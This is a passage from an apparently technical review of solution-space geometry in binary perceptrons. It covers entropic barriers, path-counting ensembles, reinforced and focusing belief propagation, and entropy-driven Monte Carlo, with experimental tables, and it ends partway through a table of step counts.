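Even where local entropy is high, a search may be unable to move between solutions by small steps. Suppose the solutions to a problem are all the configurations with an even number of +1s. Flipping any even number of weights in a solution gives another solution, so the local entropy is as high as it can be, yet no single flip leads from one solution to another. In other problems the gaps are much wider. An error-correcting code can have exponentially many code words within distance 0.2 of a central point while every two of them are at least 0.05 apart, which is 50 flips for 1,000 bits.

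Calculations that deal with this gap use the symmetric binary perceptron. Its inputs are normally distributed, and a solution must keep every weighted sum between −κ√N and κ√N. A larger κ makes this problem easier, whereas a larger required margin made the ordinary perceptron harder. Flipping all the weights of a solution gives another solution, so the solutions have no preferred direction, and their average number is a reliable guide to their typical number. The capacity is therefore ln 2 / ln(1/P(κ)), where P(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −κ and κ. For κ = 1, the capacity is 1.82. Mathematicians have proved that typical solutions are isolated here too.

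### The entropic barrier around robust solutions

*On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) calculates the local entropy around solutions that satisfy a stricter bound κ₀ than the problem requires. The calculation uses a planted model, which fixes the reference solution first and then draws patterns that this solution satisfies. In the symmetric perceptron, this gives nearly the same statistics as drawing the patterns first.

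The simplest case is the most robust reference at a low constraint density. The strictest bound that any configuration can meet is then tiny (about 0.001 at α = 0.1), so all the reference's weighted sums are close to zero. As in the ordinary perceptron, flipping a fraction d of the weights shifts each sum, divided by √N, by about 2√d, so the local entropy is roughly

d ln(1/d) + α ln P(κ/(2√d)).

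At very short distances, almost no sum reaches the bound, and the number of solutions rises with distance. As 2√d approaches κ, more sums cross the bound, and the number of solutions can fall. Further out, the growing number of configurations outweighs this effect again.

Whether the number of solutions falls as distance increases depends on κ, measured in units of √(α/ln(1/α)). Above 1.429 units, the number rises steadily. Between 1.239 and 1.429, it dips but stays positive, and below 1.239 there is a range of distances with no solutions. For example, for a problem with 1,000 patterns and κ at 1.3 units, the formula gives about e^59 solutions at the peak and e^32 at the bottom of the dip.

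This dip is the *entropic barrier*. A walk that moves at random among solutions spends most of its time where most of them are. If it started inside the barrier in this example, it would have to cross a shell with e^27 times fewer solutions, which would take exponentially long as the problem grows. Getting in from outside would be at least as hard. The barrier does not rule out a path, and the argument does not cover algorithms that pass through configurations with errors. But if a range of distances contains no solutions at all, no chain of small steps between solutions can cross it.

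Barbier and colleagues call the solutions inside the barrier a cluster of extensive entropy, meaning that their number grows exponentially with N. The definition uses only distances, so the solutions in such a cluster need not be connected by small steps.

Some evidence suggests that algorithms end up where no barrier exists. If approximate message passing, a simplified form of belief propagation, starts from a reference solution inside a barrier, it settles on estimates that describe only the local region. Without a barrier, it reaches the same estimates as from a random start. Barbier and colleagues cite numerical studies in which this always happened when the reference was a solution found by an efficient algorithm.

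The formula for the local entropy holds rigorously for vanishing constraint density, assuming that the logarithm of the number of nearby solutions is rarely far from its average. Mathematicians have proved only a weaker version of this assumption. The two threshold values come from solving the resulting equations numerically.

The same paper shows that the standard equations of one-step replica symmetry breaking contain such rare regions, but only when the parameter that controls the grouping is far above 1. Earlier work left the impression that the equations lacked these regions, because researchers had looked between 0 and 1, the range that describes typical solutions.

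### Isolated solutions around a robust reference

Most solutions counted around a robust reference are not robust themselves. In *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, Barbier (2024) showed that a planted solution is isolated whenever a positive density of its weighted sums lies at the bound. Typical solutions of the ordinary perceptron are isolated for the same reason. Most solutions near a robust reference have such a density at the bound, so a search that jumped to one of them would be stuck.

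Barbier simulated random walks that started from a robust solution at α = 0.5 and κ = 0.75. At each step, the walk tried to flip one weight and accepted the flip if the result was still a solution. According to the local entropy, the walk should have drifted to a distance proportional to the number of weights, N. But in ten runs at each of several sizes from 3,000 to 40,000 weights, the walks stayed closer to their starting points as the problem grew. The distant solutions exist, but the walks did not reach them within 1,500 attempted flips per weight.

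### Building a chain one solution at a time

The 2024 paper builds a chain of solutions to describe what a walk can reach. It starts from a robust solution x₀ and draws x₁ at random from all solutions that have a fixed overlap m with x₀, where m is close to 1. It then draws x₂ from the solutions that have overlap m with x₁, and so on. At each step, the calculation gives the logarithm of the number of available choices, divided by N. The chain continues while this value is positive and stops if it is negative.

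For large N, the *overlap matrix* fully describes the geometry of the chain. Its entry in row j and column k is the overlap between xⱼ and xₖ. The entries for neighbouring solutions equal m by construction. The others must be calculated one step at a time, because the earlier solutions are already fixed when the next is drawn. The number of unknowns grows with every step, so long chains quickly become intractable.

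Barbier first simplified the problem by assuming that each solution depends only on the one before it, so the chain has "no memory". The overlap between xⱼ and x_k is then m^|j−k|, where m is the overlap between consecutive solutions. If each step changes one weight in 1,000, m is 0.998, and the overlap with the first solution falls to 0.37 after 500 steps and to 0.05 after about 1,500.

With steps of a single flip and α = 0.5, such a chain can continue indefinitely only if κ is above a threshold that grows like √(0.91 ln N). For any fixed κ, it therefore stops once the problem is large enough. In a simulation above the threshold, with 5,000 weights and κ = 1.9, the walk lost all resemblance to its starting point, and its overlaps followed the predicted curve. At κ = 0.75, the walks followed the curve until the point where the chain was predicted to stop, but then continued very slowly for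 a few more flips.

In one case the walk went much further than predicted. With 2,000 weights and κ = 0.91, below the predicted threshold of 1.13, it moved completely away from its start after some 40,000 attempted flips per weight, so other paths must exist. The solutions on them had fewer sums close to the bound than the chain without memory predicts, and Barbier took this as a sign that successive solutions stay correlated for longer.

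He tested the idea by letting the chain return partway towards earlier solutions at regular intervals, with several nested levels of these intervals. For κ = 0.9, the highest density at which the chain could continue rose from 0.889 without memory to 0.961 with two levels and 1.015 with five. Each step changed 1% of the weights, so the chain could jump gaps that would stop a search making single flips.

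### Counting whole paths

The 2024 chain chooses each solution regardless of what can follow it. Suppose a solution has two neighbours, one a dead end and one that starts many longer paths. The chain picks each neighbour half the time, so it stops at the dead end half the time. Barbier (2025), in *Finding the right path*, therefore introduced the *connected ensemble*, which in its simplest form gives equal weight to every complete path of a chosen length, and so no weight to the dead end.

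The connected ensemble extends the weighting by local entropy. Local entropy favours a solution with many neighbours, even if each of those is isolated, but the connected ensemble also requires the neighbours to have neighbours, and so on to the end of the path. Its *free energy* is the logarithm of the number of paths, whereas local entropy measures the number of end points. To cover a large distance in small steps, Barbier let m approach 1 and the number of steps grow faster than 1/(1 − m), so that the two ends of the path have zero overlap.

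For paths without memory, each extra step changes the free energy per weight in two ways. The choice of which weights to flip adds an entropy of about d ln(1/d) for a step of length d. Keeping every weighted sum within the bound subtracts a term proportional to d, which is 4αd for κ = 1. At α = 0.5 and d = 0.001, the step adds about 0.007 and subtracts 0.002.

For an isolated solution, the loss is proportional to √d and always exceeds the gain at short distances. For solutions on a long path, the gain is larger because most of their sums are away from the bound. Solutions in the middle of a path are more robust than those at its ends, since they must have neighbours on both sides. Barbier describes the whole set as star-shaped, with a robust core that links many less robust solutions at the edge.

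Small steps are always available in the core, but the assumption of no memory can fail. Barbier checked whether there are more choices for the next solution if it stays slightly closer to an earlier one than the assumption allows. If so, the path is unstable, because a search following it would tend to turn back. For κ = 1, this happens above a density of about 0.74. The usual calculation of local entropy around these solutions shows no change at that density.

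### A Monte Carlo search along the predicted paths

Barbier then designed a Monte Carlo algorithm to follow these paths. It flips single weights at random and penalises sums near the bound, using 1 − w²/κ² as an approximate statistical weight for a pattern whose sum is w√N. It starts with κ so large that almost any configuration is a solution. Whenever the current configuration's overlap with the one at the start of the round drops below 0.05, the algorithm lowers κ by 0.005 and begins a new round. It stops if a round takes more than 1,500 attempted flips per weight.

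The tests used densities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75 and four sizes from 1,250 to 10,000 weights, with five runs of each. At all three densities, the rounds became much longer as κ approached the predicted instability, and the search eventually rejected almost every flip. The overlaps decayed exponentially, as expected for paths without memory, and the final distribution of weighted sums was close to the prediction. The fit was poorer at the highest density, which Barbier attributed to the approximate weight.

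These results support the prediction, with two reservations. First, the rounds took considerably longer in larger problems, even at the same κ. Barbier traced this to the penalty, which becomes extremely steep near the bound, and found that a milder penalty removed the effect. Second, the search was built to find one kind of path, so its failure is only weak evidence about other algorithms.

### Where paths with memory vanish

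Paths without memory are never the most numerous kind, except in trivial cases. In *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, Barbier (2026) therefore let 200 points along the path interact freely and assumed no memory only for the 700 small steps between each pair of neighbouring points. This leaves a manageable number of overlaps to optimise.

At low densities, the best paths are almost the same as those without memory. As the density rises, solutions on the same path stay similar over longer stretches and become more robust. These stretches grow without limit as the density approaches a critical value, beyond which the equations have no solution. The table compares this critical density with the capacity.

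| κ | Capacity | Density at which paths vanish | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.70 | 61% |
| 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 54% |
| 1.25 | 2.92 | 1.33 | 46% |

For κ = 1, allowing memory thus extends the range of connected paths from 0.74 to 0.98. Barbier also compared the result with the condition that solutions exist at every distance from the most robust reference. The two conditions nearly coincide at low densities and small κ. At higher values, solutions still exist at every distance after the paths have vanished, so a calculation based on end points overestimates the range in which search is easy.

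The paper does not simulate a search between 0.74 and 0.98, so its claim that local algorithms can find solutions there is still a prediction. It also gives a reason to be cautious about the 2025 tests. At the ends of the paths, solutions with and without memory have almost the same distribution of weighted sums, so a small error in the penalty could lead the search to the wrong kind of path and shift the point where it fails.

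### Unproved assumptions and the ordinary perceptron

The calculations of whole paths are not rigorous. They replace the typical number of paths with the average, which can only overestimate it. Barbier defends this by noting that solutions far apart on a path have zero overlap, which is a consistency check but does not prove the result. He also considered only one way of weighting paths, and connected solutions might be found at higher densities with others.

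Some connected solutions do exist there. Barbier and colleagues cite a proof by Abbé and colleagues that the symmetric perceptron has connected clusters with a diameter proportional to N at every density below capacity. The critical densities in the table can therefore mark where the paths that Barbier counted end, but not where all connected solutions end.

None of these path calculations covers the ordinary binary perceptron. Every weighted sum in that model must be positive, so the solutions all lean towards the average of the patterns and typically overlap positively with each other. The average number of paths may then be a poor estimate of the typical number, and Barbier lists this case among the open questions. It is therefore unknown whether connected paths in the ordinary perceptron disappear near 0.77, where the local entropy curve changes shape.

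## How belief propagation is turned into a search algorithm

Belief propagation (BP) computes magnetisations, which must be turned into a solution. Decimation does this by fixing variables step by step, while reinforced BP pushes all variables at once towards their current estimates. Focusing BP, which Baldassi and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs on several coupled copies of the problem to search for dense regions. Reinforced BP is ten years older and was not designed for this, but it turned out to be a limiting case of focusing BP. This is the main theoretical reason to think that it also searches for dense regions.

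### Decimation

BP-guided decimation runs BP until the messages converge, then fixes the variables with the most extreme magnetisations at their more likely values. It repeats both steps on the remaining variables until it finds a solution or reaches a contradiction, such as a K-SAT clause whose variables are all fixed at values that don't satisfy it.

In the earlier three-weight example, whose solutions are ++− and +−+, decimation first sets w₁ to +1. The other two weights are still undecided, so decimation picks a value for one of them, say w₂ = +1. The pattern (+,−,−) now requires w₃ = −1, and the next run of BP finds this value.

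Fixing the most certain variables first preserves the most solutions. If a variable has a magnetisation of 0.9, then 95% of the solutions have its likelier value, compared with 60% for a magnetisation of 0.2. If the magnetisations were exact, decimation could never fail, because every choice would keep at least half of the remaining solutions. Decimation fails when errors in BP's estimates lead it to a wrong choice, which it cannot undo. In random 4-SAT, decimation starts to fail at about 9.38 clauses per variable, where the solutions split into many clusters.

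Braunstein and Zecchina found that decimation also works for the binary perceptron. But decimation needs a new run of BP each time some weights are fixed, so they looked for a method that would gradually fix all the weights in a single run.

### Reinforced belief propagation

Each magnetisation m corresponds to a *field*, atanh m, which is half the logarithm of the odds of +1 against −1. BP adds up the fields that the patterns send to a weight. Fixing the weight amounts to adding an infinitely strong field. Reinforced BP instead gives every weight a finite extra field proportional to the one it already has, so strongly magnetised weights get a stronger push than weakly magnetised ones. Braunstein and Zecchina called this "a sort of smooth decimation".

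In its usual form, reinforced BP sends each weight one extra message per round,

extra message = tanh(ρ atanh m),

where m is the weight's magnetisation in the previous round. The weight treats this as a message from one more pattern. The parameter ρ starts at 0, which gives ordinary BP, and rises to 1. At ρ = 1, each weight adds its whole previous field to the new one, so the fields keep growing and the magnetisations approach +1 or −1. The algorithm takes their signs as its candidate solution.

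Holding ρ fixed until the messages settle shows how strong the push is. Let c be the *cavity magnetisation*, the value that the patterns' messages alone would give the weight. At a fixed point, the total magnetisation m satisfies

atanh m = atanh c + ρ atanh m,

and therefore

m = tanh[ atanh c / (1 − ρ) ].

A cavity magnetisation of 0.2 corresponds to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or odds of 1.5 to 1. With ρ = 0.5 the field doubles, which squares the odds to 2.25 to 1 and gives m = 0.385. With ρ = 0.9 the field is multiplied by ten, which raises the odds to about 58 to 1 and gives m = 0.966.

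This example keeps c at 0.2, but in a real run c changes too. A stronger preference in one weight changes the messages the patterns send to all the others, so the weights can adjust to one another as their preferences grow stronger. While ρ is small, a weight can still change its preferred sign, which decimation does not allow.

Braunstein and Zecchina's original version was random. In each round, for each weight, the algorithm added either the whole previous field or nothing, and the probability of adding it rose from 0 towards 1. On average, this has the same effect as adding a growing fraction ρ of the field. They ran it on perceptrons and two-layer networks. With 2,187 weights divided among 1 to 729 units, it learned 0.5 patterns per weight without error in every case.

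Another version applied full reinforcement from the first round. Each weight then keeps a running total of the fields it has received, and the patterns can add their contributions one at a time. Even with this crude version, the perceptron stored about 0.5 patterns per weight. The method resembles the later SBPI rule, which uses hidden integers.

In 2016, Baldassi and colleagues reported that reinforced BP has a capacity of about 0.75 patterns per weight in the perceptron. This is close to their earlier figure of 0.74 and just below 0.77, where the local entropy changes. But the formula for the extra message does not include the number of nearby solutions, so it was unclear why the method should depend on dense regions.

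### Replacing local entropy with coupled copies

The 2015 calculation weighted each reference configuration by the number of solutions at an exact distance, raised to the power y. The 2016 paper replaces the exact distance with a gradual penalty. For a reference W*, it defines the *local free entropy*

Φ(W*) = ln Σ_W exp[ −βE(W) − γd(W*,W) ],

where the sum runs over all configurations W and E(W) is the energy. The parameter β sets the penalty for errors, and when it is infinite only solutions count. The distance d is twice the number of weights in which W and W* differ.

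The coupling γ determines how local the count is, because each weight that differs from the reference multiplies a solution's contribution by e^(−2γ). At γ = 0, all solutions count equally regardless of distance. At γ = 0.5, each difference multiplies the contribution by about 0.37. At γ = 2.5, the factor is about 0.007, so only solutions very close to the reference matter.

Each reference then gets the weight e^(yΦ). Computing Φ directly would mean counting the solutions around every reference, but when y is a whole number the total weight can be rewritten without Φ:

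Z = Σ_W* exp[ yΦ(W*) ]

= Σ_W* ( Σ_W exp[ −βE(W) − γd(W*,W) ] )ʸ

= Σ_W* Σ_W¹ … Σ_Wʸ Πₐ exp[ −βE(Wᵃ) − γd(W*,Wᵃ) ]

= Σ_W* Σ_W¹ … Σ_Wʸ exp[ −β Σₐ E(Wᵃ) − γ Σₐ d(W*,Wᵃ) ].

The second line inserts the definition of Φ and uses exp(y ln x) = xʸ. The third expands the power into a sum over all ways of choosing one term from each of the y factors, where the chosen configurations are W¹ to Wʸ. This step requires y to be a whole number. The last line collects the exponents.

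The result describes y copies of the original problem, each with its own energy and coupled to the reference by γ. In the earlier five-bit example, the string 00000 had six solutions within one flip, including itself, so its weight at y = 3 was 6³ = 216. This is also the number of ways to place three copies on those six solutions.

An algorithm can therefore favour dense regions just by running on the coupled copies, without measuring local entropy. Baldassi and colleagues applied this idea to simulated annealing and gradient descent as well as to BP.

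The preference for dense regions comes entirely from the number of ways the copies can be arranged. The coupled system has its lowest possible energy when all the copies sit on the same solution, whether that solution is isolated or in a dense region. In a dense region, however, the copies can also spread out over exponentially many nearby solutions. A search that only lowered the energy would not favor dense regions over isolated solutions, so the method needs a search that also accounts for the number of arrangements, through either randomness or probabilities.

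It is often convenient to sum over the reference and keep only the copies. For binary weights this can be done separately for each position j, and apart from a constant factor the result is

Σ exp(γ W*ⱼ Σₐ Wᵃⱼ) = 2 cosh(γ Σₐ Wᵃⱼ),

where the first sum runs over W*ⱼ = +1 and W*ⱼ = −1. The expression is largest when the copies agree. With three copies and γ = 1, for example, full agreement at one position counts 6.5 times as much as a two-to-one split. Baldassi and colleagues call the resulting distribution over the copies the *robust ensemble*. Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina (2019), in *Shaping the learning landscape in neural networks around wide flat minima*, leave out the reference from the start and fix the overlap between every pair of copies, which identifies the same regions.

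### Deriving focusing belief propagation

The more careful way to run BP on the coupled copies is to treat the y values of each weight as one large variable and track their joint distribution. This reproduces the replica-symmetric calculation quite accurately, but it also shares that calculation's assumption of a single dense region. When there are several, it averages over them, just as ordinary BP averages over solutions, and Baldassi and colleagues considered it a poor candidate for a solver.

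Focusing BP uses a cruder approximation. For each weight, it adds one reference variable and links it to all y copies of that weight. It then assumes that every copy sends the same messages. This ignores some of the correlations between copies, but the algorithm needs to store and update only one copy.

The extra message to a copy comes through a link with coupling γ. The link contributes a factor exp(γW*Wᵃ), which makes W* and Wᵃ likely to agree but does not force them to.

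1. Each copy has the cavity magnetisation c from its own patterns. Passing through the link weakens this to c tanh γ, which is the message that reaches the reference.
2. The reference adds up the fields from the other y − 1 copies. Its magnetisation is then tanh[ (y − 1) atanh(c tanh γ) ].
3. This value passes through the link to the remaining copy, which multiplies it by tanh γ again.

The extra message is therefore

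tanh[ (y − 1) atanh(c tanh γ) ] tanh γ.

It depends on y only as an ordinary number, so y no longer has to be whole.

Suppose again that c = 0.2, with y = 10 and tanh γ = 0.5. Each copy sends the reference a message of 0.1. Nine such messages give the reference a magnetisation of 0.72, and the link reduces this to 0.36 on the way back. Combining this with the weight's own 0.2 gives a total magnetisation of 0.52. If the coupling is stronger, with tanh γ = 0.9, the total is 0.89.

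To use focusing BP as a solver, one raises γ in small steps, sometimes together with y, and lets the messages settle after each step. At first the copies spread over a large part of the configuration space. As γ grows, they draw together into a smaller region, until the magnetisations are close to +1 or −1 and their signs give a solution. One can also stop at fixed y and γ and use the messages to estimate the local entropy of the region the copies occupy.

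### Reinforced belief propagation as a limiting case

If γ is infinite, tanh γ = 1, so the extra message of focusing BP becomes tanh[ (y − 1) atanh c ]. Its field is (y − 1) atanh c.

The extra field in reinforced BP is ρ atanh m. At a fixed point, atanh m equals atanh c / (1 − ρ), so this extra field is

[ρ/(1 − ρ)] atanh c.

If y = 1/(1 − ρ), then y − 1 = ρ/(1 − ρ), and the two extra fields are the same. All the other message updates are identical, so the two algorithms have the same fixed points. Reinforced BP with ρ = 0.5 corresponds to two copies, and with ρ = 0.9 to ten. Each copy contributes the same odds once, which is why the odds of 1.5 in the numerical example were raised to the second and tenth powers.

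The proof applies only to fixed points. In practice, reinforced BP usually changes ρ continuously without waiting for the messages to converge, so the two algorithms can follow different paths.

A more serious objection is that the exact correspondence holds in the limit where the approximation behind focusing BP is least valid. At infinite γ, all the copies must equal the reference, so they are one configuration. An exact treatment would then weight every solution equally, without favouring dense regions, and would return the ordinary BP magnetisations. Focusing BP gives a different answer only because it treats the copies as independent and counts the same evidence y times. Baldassi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the correspondence "somewhat incidental".

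Their reply is that reinforced BP belongs to a family of nearly equivalent schedules, most of which avoid the problem. For any x between 0 and 1, they set

tanh γ = ρˣ and y = 1 + ρ^(1−2x)/(1 − ρ).

Setting x = 0 gives reinforced BP. With x = 0.5, both γ and y grow gradually as ρ rises, as the theory requires. The two schedules have similar effects. For a cavity magnetisation of 0.2, they give 0.385 and 0.381 at ρ = 0.5, and 0.966 and 0.938 at ρ = 0.9. Baldassi and colleagues found them equally effective at solving learning problems. They also report that the approximation breaks down only at very large γ, and at even larger γ when y is larger, so most of the search can happen before the breakdown.

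The reply makes it plausible that reinforced BP works for the same reason as focusing BP, but their similar formulas and performance do not prove it. Baldassi and colleagues claim only a "qualitative explanation" and say that focusing BP itself is not fully understood.

They cite some indirect support from another problem, random bicolouring, where reinforced BP finds solutions with shorter "whitening times" than other solvers do. Whitening releases, round by round, the variables that no constraint holds in place. Short times could mean that the solutions lie in denser regions or nearer the centre of their cluster.

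### Tests on perceptrons, committee machines and 4-SAT

Baldassi and colleagues first tested whether focusing BP settles on one dense region or averages over several. At a given distance from the reference, one-step replica symmetry breaking predicts a larger overlap within dense regions than between them. They ran focusing BP on 50 perceptron problems with 1,001 weights and 0.6 patterns per weight. As γ increased, the average overlap between copies moved from the between-region value to the within-region value, and this happened at a larger distance when y was larger. This would be expected if the algorithm first averages over several regions and then settles on one.

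The local entropy estimates are consistent with this. At the same size and density, with y = 21, they differed from the replica-symmetric prediction and were close to the one-step symmetry-breaking calculation. The comparison is not exact because that calculation used infinite y, but the estimates moved closer to it as y grew.

Baldassi and colleagues then tested a fully connected committee machine with five units and 1,605 weights in total, for which a full calculation would be very difficult. They used y = 7, raised γ from 0 to 2.5, and averaged the results over ten problems at each density.

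| Patterns per weight | Outcome of focusing BP |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Error rate fell to zero |
| 0.6 | 7 of 10 problems solved; the equations failed in the other 3 |
| 0.7 | All 10 failed, each soon after the estimated local entropy became negative |

At 0.6 patterns per weight, the algorithm found dense regions only in the problems it also solved. Baldassi and colleagues conclude that accessible dense regions exist up to almost that value. The coupled version of gradient descent reached nearly as many patterns per weight.

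This agreement supports the claim that dense regions make search possible, but the estimate of local entropy and the solution come from the same messages, so an error in the messages could spoil both. The result also does not show that a different kind of algorithm would fail above 0.6.

At densities of 0.4 and 0.5, the error rate stayed level for a while as γ increased, because the messages treated all the machine's units alike. It fell again when this symmetry broke spontaneously and the units took on different roles.

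The third test was a small one on random 4-SAT, with ten problems per density at each of two sizes. Baldassi and colleagues used y = 6 and raised γ from 0.01 to at most 0.6 in steps of 0.01, with up to 2,000 rounds of messages per step. Focusing BP found solutions at densities above 9.547, which is further than decimation got, but not all the way to 9.93, where solutions disappear.

Focusing BP was slower than reinforced BP, but its success curve looked similar to that of survey propagation with backtracking, one of the strongest 4-SAT solvers. Survey propagation passes messages about clusters of solutions rather than single solutions, and the backtracking version can undo earlier choices. The trial used too few problems to locate the limit of focusing BP precisely, but it does indicate that the method works outside neural networks.

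### Accepting a few errors

Later work on the perceptron mostly uses *approximate message passing*, which stores one value per weight and one per pattern instead of a message for every pair. Adding reinforcement turns it into a solver, just as it does for BP. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) uses this solver to search for different inputs that produce the same network output. According to the paper, several forms of the reinforcement term give similar results, but the rate at which reinforcement grows affects the solver's performance.

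*On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina, 2026) extended the method to configurations that misclassify some patterns. Each misclassified pattern multiplies a configuration's weight by e^(−β) instead of ruling the configuration out. The reinforcement strength after t rounds is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ, where r is a small rate. With r = 0.0001, it reaches 0.63 after 10,000 rounds. After each round, the algorithm takes the signs of the magnetisations, counts the errors and stops if there are few enough.

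They tested the algorithm on random patterns with 8,000 weights and 60 problems per setting. For each permitted error rate, the probability of success dropped sharply at a density that rose as they permitted more errors. They compared this density with the one at which an overlap gap, a range of missing distances, appears among configurations with that error rate. For exact solutions, they calculated that the gap appears at about 0.784, close to the change in local entropy near 0.77. Like the algorithm's limit, the calculated density rises with the permitted error rate.

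As in the earlier comparison across margins, the match covers a range of settings but is only qualitative. The calculated values are upper bounds on where the gap appears, and Malatesta and colleagues tuned β and the reinforcement rate separately for each error rate.

Tolerating errors helped at a density of 0.9, where there are typically no solutions. On a problem with 1,000 weights, the strict version of the algorithm diverged, while the version with β = 4 reached an error rate of 2.5% within 10,000 rounds. None of the other β values tested did so, and gradually increasing β during the run brought no substantial improvement.

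If search depends on dense regions, focusing BP should do badly on models that have few or no such regions, even at densities where solutions are plentiful. According to the 2019 calculations, one such model is the parity machine, a two-layer network that multiplies the outputs of its units. Another is the square wave perceptron, whose output switches repeatedly between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. In *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) calculated that when the switching is very rapid, solutions exist up to a density of 1 but have an overlap gap at every density above zero.

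### Training deeper networks

BP is harder to apply to deep networks. The outputs of the hidden units are unknown, so each training example adds its own variables to the factor graph, which then has many short loops and strong correlations. *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation* (Lucibello, Pittorino and colleagues, 2021) reports that plain BP has trouble converging on such graphs.

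One method processes the data in small batches. BP starts each batch with a prior probability for every weight and updates it using the batch's messages. The method then raises the updated probabilities to a power ρ close to 1 and uses them as the prior for the next batch. For a binary weight (±1) with mean m after the update, this multiplies the field by ρ, so the mean under the new prior is tanh(ρ atanh m), which is the message that reinforced BP sends. Repeated passes over the data push each weight's probabilities toward one value until the weights settle on a single configuration.

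Two further changes made this work in practice. The initial priors differ slightly between weights, because otherwise all the units in a layer would receive the same messages and never specialise. The algorithm also makes only one forward and one backward pass per batch instead of waiting for the messages to converge.

Lucibello and colleagues compared BP and two simplified versions of it with BinaryNet, a gradient-based method for binary networks. All the networks had two hidden layers of 501 units, with binary weights and outputs. The test errors after 100 passes over the data, averaged over five runs, were:

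| Image data set (10 classes) | BinaryNet | BP | Approximate message passing | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12.0% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.0% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 60.4% |

Message passing can train such networks about as well as gradient descent, and it tended to reach lower training error. When Lucibello and colleagues removed up to 90% of the weights at random before training, BP and the mean-field version did better than BinaryNet, while approximate message passing did worse. Message passing's time per batch grows with network size at the same rate as gradient descent's, but usually with a larger constant factor.

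The experiments covered only fully connected networks, without convolutions or batch normalisation, and an error rate near 59% on CIFAR-10 is poor for any method. The magnetisations are only approximate in these networks, even in the limit of large size. Lucibello and colleagues found that the solutions lie in flat regions, which the algorithm was designed to find. But BinaryNet had similar test errors, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether flatness improves generalisation.

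*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) also trains multi-layer networks by passing messages forward and backward once per example. Each pass over the data takes about 1.8 times as much computation as in ordinary training. Its weights are continuous, with Gaussian distributions. When it returns to a batch, it replaces that batch's old message instead of adding a new one. It therefore lacks the repeated counting of the same data that makes reinforced BP converge to a single configuration.

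*BEP* (2025) keeps the binary weights but does not use probabilities. Like SBPI, it stores a hidden integer for each weight. It updates these integers by sending binary error signals backward through the layers, so training the binary layers requires no real-valued gradients.

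## Experiments with search guided by local entropy

Monte Carlo searches, which change a configuration by small random steps, offer a more direct test than focusing BP of whether local entropy makes search easier. In focusing BP, the same messages provide both the entropy estimate and the solution, so its success does not settle the question. With Monte Carlo, researchers can run nearly the same search with and without a preference for dense regions and compare the number of steps.

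### Simulated annealing on the energy

Simulated annealing starts from a random configuration and proposes one random flip at a time. It accepts every flip that does not raise the energy, and accepts one that raises it by ΔE with probability e^(−βΔE). A flip that adds one error (ΔE = 1) has a 37% chance of acceptance at β = 1 and a 0.7% chance at β = 5. The algorithm raises β gradually, so at first it accepts many flips that raise the energy, and later almost none.

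If β rises slowly enough, annealing is certain to end in a configuration of lowest energy, but this can take far too long. *Some Remarks on Replicated Simulated Annealing* (Gripon, Löwe and Vermet, 2020) gives a safe schedule in which β is roughly ln(t)/m after t steps, where m is the highest energy barrier the search may have to cross. With a barrier of 10, reaching β = 5 takes about e^50 steps. Practical runs raise β much faster and risk getting stuck behind a barrier. In the binary perceptron, a search that accepts no increases in energy gets stuck almost immediately, even in small problems.

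### Entropy-driven Monte Carlo

In their 2015 paper on sampling solutions, Baldassi and colleagues kept the random flips but replaced the energy with the local free entropy of a reference configuration W*,

F(W*) = (1/N) ln Σ_W exp(γ W·W*),

where the sum runs over all solutions W. As before, a larger γ restricts the count to closer solutions, and the reference need not be a solution.

BP can estimate F because the factor exp(γ W·W*) only adds a field γW*ᵢ to the fields that each weight i receives from the patterns. F is then a sum of terms computed from the converged messages. Baldassi and colleagues call the search *Entropy-driven Monte Carlo*. In the version they used for most tests, it works as follows:

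1. Choose a random reference and a small γ, and run BP to estimate F.
2. Propose flipping one weight of the reference, and run BP again with the new fields.
3. Keep the flip if F has increased, and otherwise undo it.
4. If no single flip increases F, raise γ and continue from the current reference.
5. Stop when the reference is a solution.

Gradually increasing γ is called *scoping*. In the perceptron tests, tanh γ started at 0.4 and rose in steps of 0.1 to at most 0.9. Each difference from the reference therefore multiplies a solution's contribution by 0.43 at the start and by 0.05 when tanh γ reaches 0.9.

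The earlier five-bit problem shows why the order matters. Its solutions are 00000, the five strings with one 1, and the ten isolated strings with three 1s. The table gives the weighted number of solutions around each type of reference. This number is proportional to the sum inside the logarithm.

| Number of 1s in the reference | Is it a solution? | tanh γ = 0.4 | tanh γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
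| 0 | Yes | 3.93 | 1.26 |
| 1 | Yes | 3.40 | 1.08 |
| 2 | No | 3.05 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Yes, isolated | 2.90 | 1.03 |
| 4 | No | 2.55 | 0.21 |
| 5 | No | 2.02 | 0.03 |

With the smaller γ, a search that starts at 11111 and continues past the first solution can reach 00000, because changing a 1 to a 0 always increases the count. With the larger γ, it gets stuck at an isolated solution with three 1s. But in large problems, the best reference for a small γ may still misclassify some patterns, so the search eventually has to raise γ.

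Baldassi and colleagues also compared the reference configurations with their calculations, using perceptrons with 201 weights and a density of 0.6. They let the search continue after it found a solution. The local entropy was close to the predicted curve, and closer when the search sometimes accepted decreases in F early on. The reference configurations misclassified fewer than two patterns on average in almost all cases, and most often none, although reducing the number of errors was not an objective of the search.

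### Step counts and total cost

For the main comparison, Baldassi and colleagues ran both methods on perceptrons with 201 to 1,601 weights, using 100 random pattern sets per size. They ran annealing on each problem with a fast schedule first, then with slower ones until it found a solution. They counted only the last attempt, which favoured annealing.

At a density of 0.3, both methods solved every problem. The number of annealing steps grew approximately as exp(0.0088N), and the number of entropy-driven steps as N^1.23. At 0.6, entropy-driven search still solved every problem, with N^1.74 steps. Annealing failed on some problems with 201 weights and on all those with 401, even at the slowest schedule. The fitted curves give these typical numbers of steps:

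| Method and density | 201 weights | 1,601 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Annealing, 0.3 | 33,000 | 7 billion |
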